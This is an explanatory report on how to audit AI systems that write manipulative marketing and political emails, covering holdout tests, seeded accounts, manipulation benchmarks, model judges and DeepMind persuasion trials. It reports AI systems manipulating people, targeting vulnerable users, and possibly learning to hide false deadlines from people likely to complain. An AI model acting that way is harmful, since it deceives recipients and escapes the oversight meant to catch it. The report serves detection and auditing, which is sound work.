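| 100% | 5.0% and 10.0% | 430 |

Most companies don't have 1.5 million recipients available for such a test. With 100,000 people in each group, the test would detect the difference only about one time in six. The software may be able to find the affected people more easily than the operator can, because it records how each person responds. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, for example, learned to single out the 2 per cent of users who rewarded harmful replies.

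Even a large enough test would show only that the software's emails lead to more sales than plain emails do, which an operator who wasn't already suspicious would take as good news.

### Why real mailings are harder to test

The calculation assumes that everyone in a group gets the same treatment, but a language model can write a different email for each person. A split test can compare that model with another one, but it can't measure the effect of an email that only one person received. Grouping the emails by a feature, such as a deadline, and comparing them with the rest doesn't isolate that feature's effect. The software chose who got a deadline, often because they had responded to one before, so the two groups of people already differed. Deceptive Design says that such a system can produce different outputs from the same inputs, so companies will struggle to account for exactly how it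 treats people.

The effect may also be spread over many emails. Suppose the rise from 5 to 10 per cent comes from 50 weekly emails that each add 0.1 percentage points. To test the first email, the operator would again have to distinguish 5.0 from 5.1 per cent, which would take about 750,000 people in each group even if it tested only people who were affected. Comparing people who got the whole series with people who got none would require fewer people, but it would take a year.

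Some harm appears only after the test has ended. If a false deadline pushes a member into buying an annual plan in January, a two-week test would record only the sale, though she may stop going in March and regret the purchase in the summer.

Earlier emails may already have changed how everyone in the test behaves. Suppose 5 per cent of members used to renew at full price each month. After a year of discount emails, many have learned to wait for a discount. A new split test finds that 3 per cent renew at full price and 6 per cent renew when offered a discount, so discounts double renewals. Compared with never having sent discounts, the gain is only one percentage point, and each renewal brings in less money. The test correctly measures what would happen if the company stopped sending these members discounts today, but it can't show that earlier emails taught them to wait. People annoyed by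 the emails may also have unsubscribed already, so they aren't in either group.

### What complaints, unsubscribes and refunds reveal

Recipients do sometimes expose a problem. Rob Pike published the AI Village's thank-you email, and a reporter asked about Gaskell's "exclusive" and learned that it wasn't one. Sergeeva and colleagues found that emotional or deceptive subject lines led to fewer opens and more spam marks and reports. Their evidence is thin, since the inbox contained only two emails they classed as deceptive, and participants treated one much less harshly than the other. But it suggests that some manipulation harms the sender right away.

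Complaints can also be a much more sensitive measure than purchases because they are usually rare. Suppose one recipient in a thousand normally complains, but one in twenty of the manipulated 2 per cent do. The overall complaint rate then almost doubles, from 0.1 to 0.198 per cent. By the same formula, detecting this would take about 24,000 people in each group, compared with 750,000 for purchases. An operator that tracks only sales may therefore miss manipulation that complaints could reveal.

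Recipients complain only if they realise that something is wrong and blame the sender. They are most likely to do so when they can quickly discover a lie, such as a fake reply, a refund that doesn't exist or a "final" deadline that returns the following week. Crude emotional pressure and too many emails also provoke complaints. A well-chosen appeal to a recipient's anxiety is less likely to, because she may think the decision was her own.

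Unsubscribes are harder to interpret. Participants in Sergeeva and colleagues' study mainly objected to getting too many irrelevant emails, so an operator who sees unsubscribes rise could reasonably send fewer emails but keep using a manipulative one. Some participants avoided unsubscribing because they feared it would confirm that their address was in use. Others used the spam button only if unsubscribing failed. People were also more forgiving of a company's tactics if they had a good earlier relationship with it, so a trusted sender may get less warning than an unfamiliar one.

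Refunds should reveal regretted purchases, but only if buyers regret them in time to return them. In the book experiment, people whom the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely than anyone else to swap their book for a dollar, so a shop watching its returns would have seen nothing unusual. Ordinary customers are never told which books are sponsored, but when the researchers told participants, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot.

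An operator can make its software count complaints and unsubscribes against an email, as well as sales in its favour. This should discourage tactics that annoy most people. But software that keeps a record of each recipient could also learn who complains, and send false deadlines only to people who don't. Complaints would then fall while the manipulation continued.

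## Auditing the emails and their effects

An operator that wants to know whether its software manipulates people has to look for evidence rather than wait for complaints. Outsiders can create email accounts and record what arrives, but they usually need the operator's cooperation, or a law that compels it, to learn how the emails affect people.

### Seeded accounts

A seeded account is an address that an auditor creates to receive and record a sender's emails. Auditors don't need the sender's permission to use one, so they can study senders who would not agree to an audit. The best example is *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023), a study of more than 300,000 emails that over 3,000 American campaigns and organisations sent during the 2020 election cycle. A 2020 working paper by Mathur, Wang and colleagues, with the same main title, covered the first 100,000 emails.

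Joining thousands of mailing lists by hand is slow. Hamin (2018), in *don’t ignore this*, mentions a team that needed nine months and many undergraduates to join 2,903. Hamin, who later worked on the 2020 study, instead wrote a program that opened each candidate's website and looked for a form with a title like "Subscribe" or "Email Updates". If it found none, it tried other pages on the site for up to 20 seconds. The program gave each campaign a different version of one Gmail address, so if anyone else wrote to that version, Hamin knew which campaign had shared it.

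The program filled in a form on 36 per cent of 4,094 sites from the directory of ActBlue, a Democratic fundraising platform, and on 75 per cent of 393 sites from a list of candidates for higher offices. Well-organised campaigns are more likely to have a form that a program can find, so a collection made this way probably underrepresents small campaigns.

The 2020 study measured six tactics for getting people to open an email. The examples in the table come from The Cyber Post.

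| Tactic | What the recipient sees |
|---|---|
| Obscured name | A "From" line that hides who sent the email |
| Ongoing thread | A sender called something like "John, me (2)", as if she had already replied |
| False "Re:" or "Fwd:" | A new email that looks like a reply or a forwarded message |
| Withheld information | "bumping this for you" |
| Sensationalism | "(no!) Mark Kelly SLANDERED!" |
| Urgency | "April Deadline (via Team Graham)" |

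The top three tactics use the layout of the inbox to deceive, and the median active sender used them in 5 per cent of emails. The other three rely on curiosity or pressure, and the median active sender used them in 37 per cent. In the working paper, 99 per cent of senders used at least one of the six occasionally.

The researchers trained software to recognise manipulative patterns, then labelled and analysed the results by hand, according to Caballar's (2021) article for Princeton's computer science department. Some tactics are easier to verify than others. A seeded account that never writes to anyone can't receive a genuine reply, so a "Re:" in the subject line is almost certainly false. Sensationalism, however, is a matter of judgement. An urgent subject line may be honest, and an auditor can often find out only by waiting to see whether the sender repeats the "final" deadline.

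Seeded accounts can also reveal some hidden sender practices. Accounts in different parts of the country received different versions of the same email, which showed that senders were running split tests. The working paper found 200 senders that had shared the researchers' addresses with others. According to MediaPost's *Political Email Campaigns Use 'Devious' Fundraising Tactics, Princeton Study Finds*, 114 of them had no privacy policy and 14 had a policy in which they claimed not to share personal information.

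Spam traps are email addresses that no person uses or signs up to mailing lists, so a sender who writes to one has been careless about where its list came from. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that two organisations that run spam traps found WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, far more aggressive in sending email than ActBlue. One of the organisations said it didn't care what the emails were about, so its data are evidence about sending habits rather than manipulation.

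Auditors can reuse an email archive to study other questions. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran detection software on material from American candidates, including 2,076 archived emails. They found that detectable AI content rose significantly from 2023 to 2025 and that campaigns frequently didn't disclose it. The text detector makes mistakes and needs at least 70 tokens (words or parts of words), so it doesn't work on subject lines. It also doesn't distinguish manipulative AI-written emails from honest ones.

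### What a blank account misses

A seeded account has no history of reactions, which is a serious problem for auditing software that chooses emails by how people reacted to earlier ones. David Kralik, a former consultant to the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, told The Parallax in *How political campaigns target you via email* that his team was already targeting people this way in 2008, sending a different email to those who had opened the last two. Chen, Borah and colleagues (2024) describe campaigns tracking who opens emails, clicks, signs petitions and donates. According to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, the company's software considers, among other things, how many notifications of the same type a person has clicked.

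Suppose the exercise company's software sends false deadlines only to the 2 per cent of recipients who respond to them. If seeded accounts were like a random sample of recipients, 100 of them would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one target. But a seeded account that has never clicked on anything has no history that would lead the software to pick it, so the real chance could be close to zero, however many accounts the auditor creates.

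She can give her accounts a history. For example, she could sign up 40 on the same day and program half to click only on deadlines and the other half to click only on news about classes. If the deadline clickers are getting many more deadlines than the others three months later, the software is learning from clicks. That result would show that the targeting exists, but not how many real people it affects. The test also becomes expensive if the software learns from purchases, because the accounts then have to buy things.

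Real recipients can share their emails instead, as 190 people did for ProPublica. These recipients have genuine histories, but volunteers may be more suspicious of marketing than the people a manipulative system would target.

The email provider also complicates an audit because it decides where each email goes. The Markup (2020) studied how Gmail sorts political email and found that, among senders with at least two emails in its sample, 42 per cent never got one into the primary inbox. Counting the emails sent therefore overstates what people see, and Gmail may sort a real user's email differently from the email in the study. The same doubt applies to a North Carolina State University study of political bias in spam filters, because all 102 of its accounts were made up. The Republican National Committee based a complaint against Google on that study.

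None of these accounts can show whether an email changed what anyone did. Mummalaneni, Wang and Isaac (2024) came closer. They linked 764 emails from 19 Democratic presidential candidates to donations, and allowed for differences between candidates and between their recipients. Linking emails to donations can suggest which wording brings in money. But a campaign may save its most emotional wording for days when people would give anyway, and a donation doesn't show whether the donor was glad to have made it.

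### Measuring harm with a holdout group

To measure effects, an operator needs a holdout group, like the one at the delivery app that Jeunen and colleagues followed. For an audit, it is usually better to send this group plain emails as often as everyone else is emailed, because the comparison then measures what the software adds. If the group gets no email, the comparison measures the effect of emailing people at all.

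The auditor should compare the groups on outcomes the software is not rewarded for, such as refunds, cancellations and spending six months later. Some months after a purchase, she should also ask people in both groups whether they would make it again.

Suppose each group has 10,000 people, and the auditor manages to ask every buyer.

| | Holdout group | Software's emails |
|---|---|---|
| Bought a plan | 500 | 600 |
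| Glad they bought it | 450 | 500 |
| Regret buying it | 50 | 100 |

The auditor should compare total purchases and regrets in the two groups of 10,000, which are alike because people were assigned to them at random. The software brought 100 extra purchases and 50 extra regrets, or one extra regret for every two extra purchases. The company might point out that 83 per cent of the software's buyers are glad, not far below the 90 per cent in the holdout group. Those percentages don't isolate the software's effect, because it changed who bought and the two sets of buyers aren't alike.

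Many buyers won't answer questions about regret, and those who feel foolish may be the least likely to. Refund and attendance records capture regret less completely, but they cover every buyer.

### How long a holdout has to last

A company can get the wrong answer if it ends such a comparison too soon. For a year, Facebook's data scientists sent some users only a few of their most relevant notifications. According to their post, quoted in the blog entry *Analytics at Meta* (2023), visits fell at first and then slowly recovered. By the end of the year, these users were more satisfied and were using Facebook more than the early results had led the company to expect. A team that had stopped after a few weeks would have concluded that fewer notifications meant less use.

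That is rare public evidence from a long test in a messaging system, and the results favoured restraint. However, the test changed both the number and the relevance of notifications, so it doesn't show which mattered. The main behaviour it measured was also use of Facebook, which the company wanted anyway.

*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of experiments at technology companies, gives a rough idea of the delay. When a social network changes how it ranks content, the effect on daily users can take about a month to reach half its eventual size. If half of the remaining effect then appears each month, a two-week test catches only about 29 per cent of the total, and a three-month test about 88 per cent. An effect can also reverse. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above the holdout group's.

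*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) uses a mathematical model to show that the opposite error is also possible, in which a change improves retention in a split test but permanently damages it afterwards. Suppose the exercise company gains 100 casual and 100 committed members each month. If it keeps 50 per cent of casual members and 90 per cent of committed ones from one month to the next, its membership settles at 200 casual and 1,000 committed.

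New emails then raise casual retention to 70 per cent but annoy committed members, whose retention falls to 87 per cent. In the first month, the company keeps 1,010 of its 1,200 members instead of 1,000, so the emails look like a success. But the losses of committed members accumulate every month. Total membership drops below 1,200 in the fifth month and eventually settles at about 1,100.

Following people for longer can also change whether a campaign looks profitable. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tracked subscribers after two experiments that included price offers. In the first, the effects on revenue were still mostly negative 18 months later.

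Few companies want to wait so long, so some predict the long-term result instead. *Neural Optimization with Adaptive Heuristics for Intelligent Marketing System* (2024) describes an email marketing test that used each purchase's expected value over the next year, because waiting a year was unrealistic. That may be good enough for comparing sales, but it is a poor way to find manipulation. If a member buys the same plan after a true message or a false deadline, the prediction is the same, even if the false deadline makes her much more likely to cancel. The test also recorded the actual long-term metric, which would reveal such a difference only if the designers kept tracking it.

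*SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, warns that companies usually leave holdouts running for a long time and end them without learning anything. It recommends starting one only to answer a clear question. For an audit, the operator should write down the outcomes to be measured and the end date beforehand, partly so that nobody can stop the holdout on a day when the results look good.

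### Searching for the people who are harmed

An average can hide harm to a small group, so an auditor can compare the system with the holdout within many groups. But if she checks 40 unrelated groups, each with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, she should expect two false alarms even if the software harms nobody, and the chance of at least one is 87 per cent.

She could require stronger evidence for each group. Dividing 5 per cent by 40 gives a threshold of 0.125 per cent, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm to at most 5 per cent, but she will miss more real harm. If she is worried about a few particular groups, such as older members or people who recently lost a job, it is better to name them before looking at the results.

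If the auditor doesn't know which recipients to worry about, she can split the data at random into two halves. She searches the first half freely, perhaps training a model to predict which recipients have more refunds because of the software. She then stops changing the model and uses it to pick out the tenth of the other half who look most vulnerable. Within that tenth, she compares the system with the holdout. This is a single test on new data, so the earlier search doesn't make a false alarm more likely.

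This also makes better use of a limited list. If 2 per cent of recipients are affected and the chosen tenth contains half of them, one person in ten there is affected, compared with one in fifty across the whole list. In the earlier example of purchases, that cuts the number needed in each group from 750,000 to about 31,000, though the list must still be very large because those people have to come from a tenth of half of it.

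The auditor has to sort people using only information from before the experiment began. She can't single out those who got the most deadline emails, because the software chose them by their reactions during the experiment, and the holdout group has no equivalent. She should also have the same earlier data as the software. If the software identifies anxious people from years of clicks and she has only their age and postcode, she will probably miss them.

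### Reading the logs

According to Deceptive Design, the legal scholars Mark Leiser and Cristiana Santos rank deceptive designs by how hard they are to see. An investigator can photograph a nagging pop-up, and she can go through a questionnaire several times to map how it leads people to different offers. She needs to see inside a complex personalised system to understand exactly how it works.

To audit automated email, an auditor needs the operator's logs. A useful log records the text of each email, the recipient, the other versions the software could have sent, the probability it gave each version, the recipient's response and the target metric used that day. From these records an auditor can see which versions performed best, whether the share of deadline emails is slowly rising, and whether a few people get most of them.

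The recorded chances matter because the software doesn't choose recipients at random. Suppose the log contains 1,000 emails to eager members and 1,000 to reluctant ones. Each email to an eager member had an 80 per cent chance of including a deadline, and each email to a reluctant member had a 20 per cent chance.

| Members | Deadline emails | Purchases after them | Plain emails | Purchases after them |
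|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 800 | 64 | 200 | 14 |
| Reluctant | 200 | 4 | 800 | 24 |

Deadline emails had no advantage on average, although 6.8 per cent of them led to a purchase, compared with 3.8 per cent of plain ones. The gap arose because the software sent deadlines mostly to people who buy more. To correct for this, the auditor divides each purchase by the probability that the software would choose the email that preceded it. The corrected totals are 64/0.8 + 4/0.2 = 100 purchases for deadline emails and 14/0.2 + 24/0.8 = 100 for plain ones, or 5 per cent of the 2,000 emails in each case.

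This method needs some randomness in the choices, which Thompson sampling provides. It fails for people the software would never send a plain email, because there are no plain emails to reweight. It is much harder to use when a language model writes each email from scratch, since nobody knows how likely the model was to include a deadline. If the log contains only purchases, the corrected figure covers only purchases.

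An auditor can also learn from what happens when software changes its target metric. Instagram's notification software used to favour people who were likely to click. Meta (2022) explains that engineers switched to targeting people whose activity a notification would increase. The software then sent substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement, which suggests that many of the earlier ones had gone to people who would have used the app anyway.

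An operator could also test this by subtracting refunds from the software's reward. If deadline emails then become rare, the old reward was probably why the software kept sending them. Making the change for only a random half of recipients would help separate its effect from the end of the January rush, which could also make these emails rarer.

The operator writes the logs and could leave emails out. An auditor can check for missing emails by comparing the logs with the emails that seeded accounts received, but she still can't see how a message affected a reader's reasoning.

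### Who can demand the evidence

In the European Union, the most direct rule is Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when three conditions are met. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban on software that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation has the same harm requirement.

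The ban covers effects as well as aims, so an operator can't escape it just by saying it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. National authorities enforce the ban and can require a company to hand over documents and data. The Act's preamble says the ban should not affect common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, so it probably doesn't cover most marketing email.

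Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Detailed rules on how to apply for non-public data have been in force since October 2025. A national regulator vets the researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests and study a systemic risk, such as harm to consumers or public debate.

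This could in principle give access to the notification and email records of LinkedIn, Pinterest or Facebook, which all count as very large platforms. It doesn't cover Duolingo, Netflix or an ordinary shop, however many emails they send. An individual in the EU can ask any company for the data it holds about her, which could include her persuasion profile, but she can't get other recipients' data for comparison.

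American law mostly addresses false statements. In *Political Spam*, Slawson (2024) explains that the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 requires marketers to include an unsubscribe link and prohibits materially misleading headers, sender names and subject lines. He adds that the Act had little discernible effect on the amount or character of unsolicited email. Recipients can't sue under the Act, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can, and it can also demand a company's records.

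CAN-SPAM covers commercial email, so a political campaign can disguise a donation request as a reply without breaking it, while a shop that does this with an advert risks breaking the law. Twenty-six states passed laws on deceptive AI content in elections between 2019 and 2025, but most apply only in the months before a vote. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that candidates in those states didn't produce measurably less AI content overall, though there was a modest difference in federal races. A federal proposal from October 2026 would require labels on altered video and audio of candidates, but it wouldn't affect the text of emails.

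### Proving harm in court

A legal test based on harm has the same measurement problem as an audit. To apply Article 5 to the exercise company, an authority would need evidence of the technique, of a changed decision and of significant harm. Seeded accounts might provide evidence of the technique. The authority would want a holdout group to show a changed decision, and it would need to follow people for months to show significant harm.

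Even excellent evidence may not fit the Act's wording. In the example with 10,000 people in each group, the software caused 50 extra regrets, but nobody can tell which 50 of the 100 people who regret buying would not have bought without it. If an unused plan costs €120, the total loss is €6,000, or €600,000 for a list of a million people. The Act covers harm to groups as well as individuals, so the total may matter more than each person's €120, but the Act sets no threshold for "significant" harm.

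The words "reasonably likely" allow an authority to act before the harm has happened. It could cite trials at other companies or the nature of the technique as evidence. It would still struggle if the software harmed only a small group that nobody had identified.

The test also gives operators a reason not to measure regret. A company that runs a long holdout and counts regrets creates evidence that an authority can demand, while one that looks only at sales has nothing incriminating to hand over. The FTC faces a similar problem when it calls a practice unfair, because it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.

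Rules against false claims avoid much of the difficulty of auditing effects. EU consumer law already bans traders from falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time to rush buyers, and it requires no proof that the claim changed a decision. In *Brown v. Old Navy* (2025), the Washington State Supreme Court held that the state's commercial email law forbids any false or misleading information in a subject line. In cases like these, a regulator may need only an auditor who collects emails through a few seeded accounts and checks whether the offers end when stated.

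But such rules can't deal with software that has learned to send a true statement to the people whom that statement upsets most. To stop this, a regulator has to show how the emails affected those people, which takes a holdout group. Neither Article 5 nor CAN-SPAM requires an ordinary marketer to keep one.

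## Auditing the model that writes the emails

A holdout group reveals harm only after real people have received the emails. If a language model writes the emails, an auditor can test the model before it writes to any real people. She can compare the emails it writes to different invented recipients, try to provoke it into manipulation, pay volunteers to talk to it, or search for an aim it acquired in training.

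### Paired recipients

In a paired-recipient test, the auditor gives the model two profiles that differ in one trait and compares the resulting emails. For the exercise company, both profiles might describe a 42-year-old woman who went to nine classes and let her membership lapse in May, but one adds that she is behind on her credit-card payments. The instructions and the offer stay the same, so any consistent difference between the emails must come from the debt.

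An audit needs to compare many pairs of emails, because a language model rarely writes the same email twice. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) used 300 requests, such as a message asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts, each with one version for a woman and one for a man. Thirteen models responded to all 600 versions, and another language model compared the persuasive style of the responses. The differences followed stereotypical gender patterns.

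The number of pairs the auditor needs depends on the size of the difference. Suppose the exercise company's model puts false urgency into 20 per cent of emails to members in debt and 10 per cent of emails to other members. By the formula for split tests, she needs about 200 pairs. If the rates were 2 and 1 per cent, she would need about 2,300. She can test that many because nobody has to receive the emails or buy anything.

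Suppose she runs 200 pairs. In 4 of them both emails contain false urgency and in 144 neither does, so those pairs don't show whether debt makes a difference. In the other 52, only one email contains it, and in 36 of these it is the email to the member in debt. If debt made no difference, false urgency would be equally likely to appear in either email of each of the 52 pairs, and a split as uneven as 36 to 16 would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred tests. The pairs should describe many different members, because 200 emails to one invented woman would show only how the model treats that woman.

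Emails that differ between profiles aren't necessarily manipulative. Offering a cheaper plan to a member in debt may be considerate, but falsely warning that the price will rise on Friday is manipulative. The auditor therefore has to decide beforehand what counts against the model. A program can check deadlines and prices against the facts in the model's instructions. Scoring appeals to shame and fear requires judgement, and whoever does it shouldn't know which profile each email was written for.

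An auditor must also compare emails that make the same request. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) audited campaign messages about energy for readers of different ages and genders. One message for women over 65 mentions children and grandchildren, and one for women aged 18 to 24 promises a better career. But the first promotes renewable energy and the second promotes the "pro-energy" side, so this pair alone can't show that age caused the different appeals.

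The live system may record only that a recipient clicks on emails about paying in instalments, not whether she is in debt. The test profiles should therefore contain the same kind of data the system uses, such as two click histories that differ only in those clicks. Even then, the test finds unfair treatment only for traits the auditor thought to include.

An auditor should also test a whole series of emails. In the four-turn chats that *CogManip* (2026) analysed, models tended to obscure the issue and flatter the user early on, invent facts and authorities in the middle, and use emotional blackmail towards the end. If a series of emails developed in the same way, an auditor who read only the first would miss the invented facts and the emotional blackmail.

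### Benchmarks for manipulation

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that auditors can give to any model to compare the results. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) created one called *DarkBench* for dark patterns, which are designs that get people to act against their own intentions. They wrote prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour, used language models to produce more in the same style, and checked the results. They then gave the 660 prompts to 14 models, three of which also judged all the replies.

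| Category | What the model does | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Tries to make the user feel that it is a friend | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Produces harmful material, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Suggests that it is a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favours its developer's products | 29% |
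| Sycophancy | Reinforces the user's opinions dishonestly | 13% |

The average across the categories ranged from 30 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. All these models are now old, and because the prompts were designed to cause trouble, the rates don't measure how often these patterns appear in ordinary use. Sneaking is the most relevant category for email, since a marketer may ask a model to polish an accurate offer and get back an inaccurate one. Kran and colleagues left out nagging and confirmshaming (as in a button that reads "No thanks, I don't care about my health"), which an email auditor would also want to test for.

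Another kind of benchmark tests whether a model will try to persuade people of something harmful. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which has 100 topics in each of six categories, from harmless opinions to plainly harmful acts such as violence and human trafficking. The researchers tell a model to persuade a user, played by GPT-4o, who starts out disagreeing. After each message, a judge decides whether the model refused, tried to persuade or replied without trying. The judge ignores whether the user was persuaded, because an attempt that fails on one person may work on another.

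In 2025, GPT-4o tried to persuade users on 59 of the 100 plainly harmful topics but refused every request to help with the same acts directly. Its safety training had evidently prepared it better to refuse help with harmful acts than to refuse to persuade people to commit them. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that newer versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT and Claude made far fewer attempts at harmful persuasion after FAR.AI told the developers about these results.

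Not every model improved. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on the plainly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro tried about 90 per cent of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25 per cent on its high one. Earlier Gemini versions had also varied widely from one release to the next. An operator therefore can't rely on last year's result after a model update or a switch to a cheaper setting.

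These tests instruct the model to persuade, but unintended steering happens without that instruction. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) adapted the same benchmark to test for unrequested persuasion. The researchers altered the internal activity of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make it behave as if it were evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. None of these changes significantly affected how often it tried to persuade, and it never did so on plainly harmful topics. This is mildly reassuring, but the model had not been trained on recipients' clicks.

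### Why benchmarks disagree

Persuasion tests can rank the same models very differently, so a company may not be able to rely on one test's ranking to choose the least manipulative model. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared nine published tests on the same 15 models, and seven different models came first in at least one test. Across the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Among the five most advanced models the average was 0.00, although five models are too few for a precise figure.

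Refusals explain part of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion but in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation, where it often refused to take part. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but when the researchers asked it to argue for a false claim, it corrected the claim in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. The paragraphs that argued for the claim succeeded 91 per cent of the time, compared with a median of 63 per cent for all the models.

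A low score on a manipulation benchmark can mean that a model is bad at manipulation or that it is capable but unwilling. An email company should want to know which, because its instructions will rarely resemble the benchmark's. A model that refuses to play a con artist may still write a firm last reminder about a lapsed membership.

Tests of manipulation also give conflicting results when refusals are less of a problem. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) ranked models by how often they manipulated in five settings where the instructions permitted it. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055, and the model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least in a sales task. Testing a model on the kind of email the company sends is therefore safer than trusting a general ranking.

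### Errors of automated judges

Nobody can read every email in a large audit, so auditors use a model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's text. Model judges are fairly good at simple yes-or-no questions. In tests by Kowal and colleagues, the judge agreed with the majority of three human readers on 84 per cent of messages overall and 77 per cent of messages about harmful topics. But it could not grade the strength of a persuasion attempt. When the researchers told a model to persuade at a set intensity from 1 to 100, the judge's estimates of that number were no better than chance, and it gave some values, such as 85, far too often.

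Audit results also depend on the choice of judge. For the same conversations, GPT-4o's measured attempt rate on harmful topics ranged from 56 to 65 per cent across five judges. In *DarkBench*, the Gemini judge was more lenient than the other judges in scoring brand bias in Gemini's own replies. An auditor should therefore use at least one judge from a different company than the model that writes the emails.

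Some of the most useful figures on automated judges come from part of a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The study's judge looked for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It was right in 94.8 per cent of clear cases but only 57.3 per cent of difficult ones. People had trouble with the difficult cases too. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and about −0.05 with laypeople.

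Even a judge that does well on clear cases raises many false alarms when manipulation is rare. Suppose it catches 94 per cent of manipulative emails and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. In a batch of 10,000 emails, 100 of them manipulative, it flags 94 manipulative emails and 495 honest ones. Only about one in six flagged emails is manipulative, so a person has to read the flagged emails before anyone concludes that the model writes manipulative ones.

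This affects paired tests less, because the judge makes the same mistakes on both sides. If the true rates of false urgency are 20 and 10 per cent, this judge would report about 23 and 14 per cent, so the gap shrinks only from 10 points to about 9. A paired test can still mislead if the judge makes different mistakes on the two sides, for example by treating any mention of debt as pressure.

### Google DeepMind's trials with people

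A judge can't tell whether manipulative texts work. To find out whether such texts do, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or read information cards, and rated their opinion again.

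One version of the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. The other had only the goal and a warning not to deceive the participant or invent information. The cards in the control group also argued for one side.

Participants then had two chances to act on their opinion. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see an adviser and invest some of their bonus. In health, they compared two food supplements, and could then ask for advice and spend some of their bonus on a trial pack. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

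The table gives the share of people who had the intended response to the model or the cards, calculated from the study's counts. "Became more convinced" covers people who started neutral or on the favoured side and moved at least half the remaining distance towards it. "Changed sides" covers people who started on the other side.

| Subject and outcome | Model told to manipulate | Model given only the goal | Information cards |
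|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: became more convinced | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: became more convinced | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
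| Health: became more convinced | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for advice | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for a trial pack | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Both versions of the model influenced opinions about policy and finance more than the cards did. They also got significantly more people to sign petitions and invest their bonus, but not to donate or see an adviser. In health, neither version changed what people did. The version told to manipulate got more people to change sides than the cards did, while fewer people became more convinced with the version given only a goal than with the cards.

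The gap between the model and the cards can't be attributed to manipulation, because a conversation differs from a set of cards in many other ways. The health cards, which looked like focus group reviews, were also much more convincing than the finance cards. This may partly explain why the model seemed so strong in finance and so weak in health. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful in health, perhaps because of its safety training on medical topics.

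Indian participants also differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more likely to make commitments on policy and health, although fewer of them became more convinced. These comparisons include the people who read cards, so they show that populations respond differently to persuasion in general rather than to AI in particular. A company that tests its emails only on Americans could still misjudge their effect on its Indian customers.

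### Frequency and effect are different things

The most useful comparison for an email audit is between the version of the model told to manipulate and the version given only a goal. In the policy studies, the judge found at least one manipulative technique in 30.3 per cent of the first version's replies and 8.8 per cent of the second's. Yet the first version was not significantly more effective on any of the four policy outcomes.

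The extra manipulation may still have had an effect. The share of people who became more convinced about policy differed by about one percentage point, but the data are consistent with a true difference of up to about six. The version told to manipulate also did significantly better on both measures of opinion in health and on one in finance. Akbulut and colleagues counted techniques only in the policy conversations, so the difference in propensity in health and finance is unknown. The safest conclusion is that propensity doesn't reliably predict efficacy.

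People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations. For instance, the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is.

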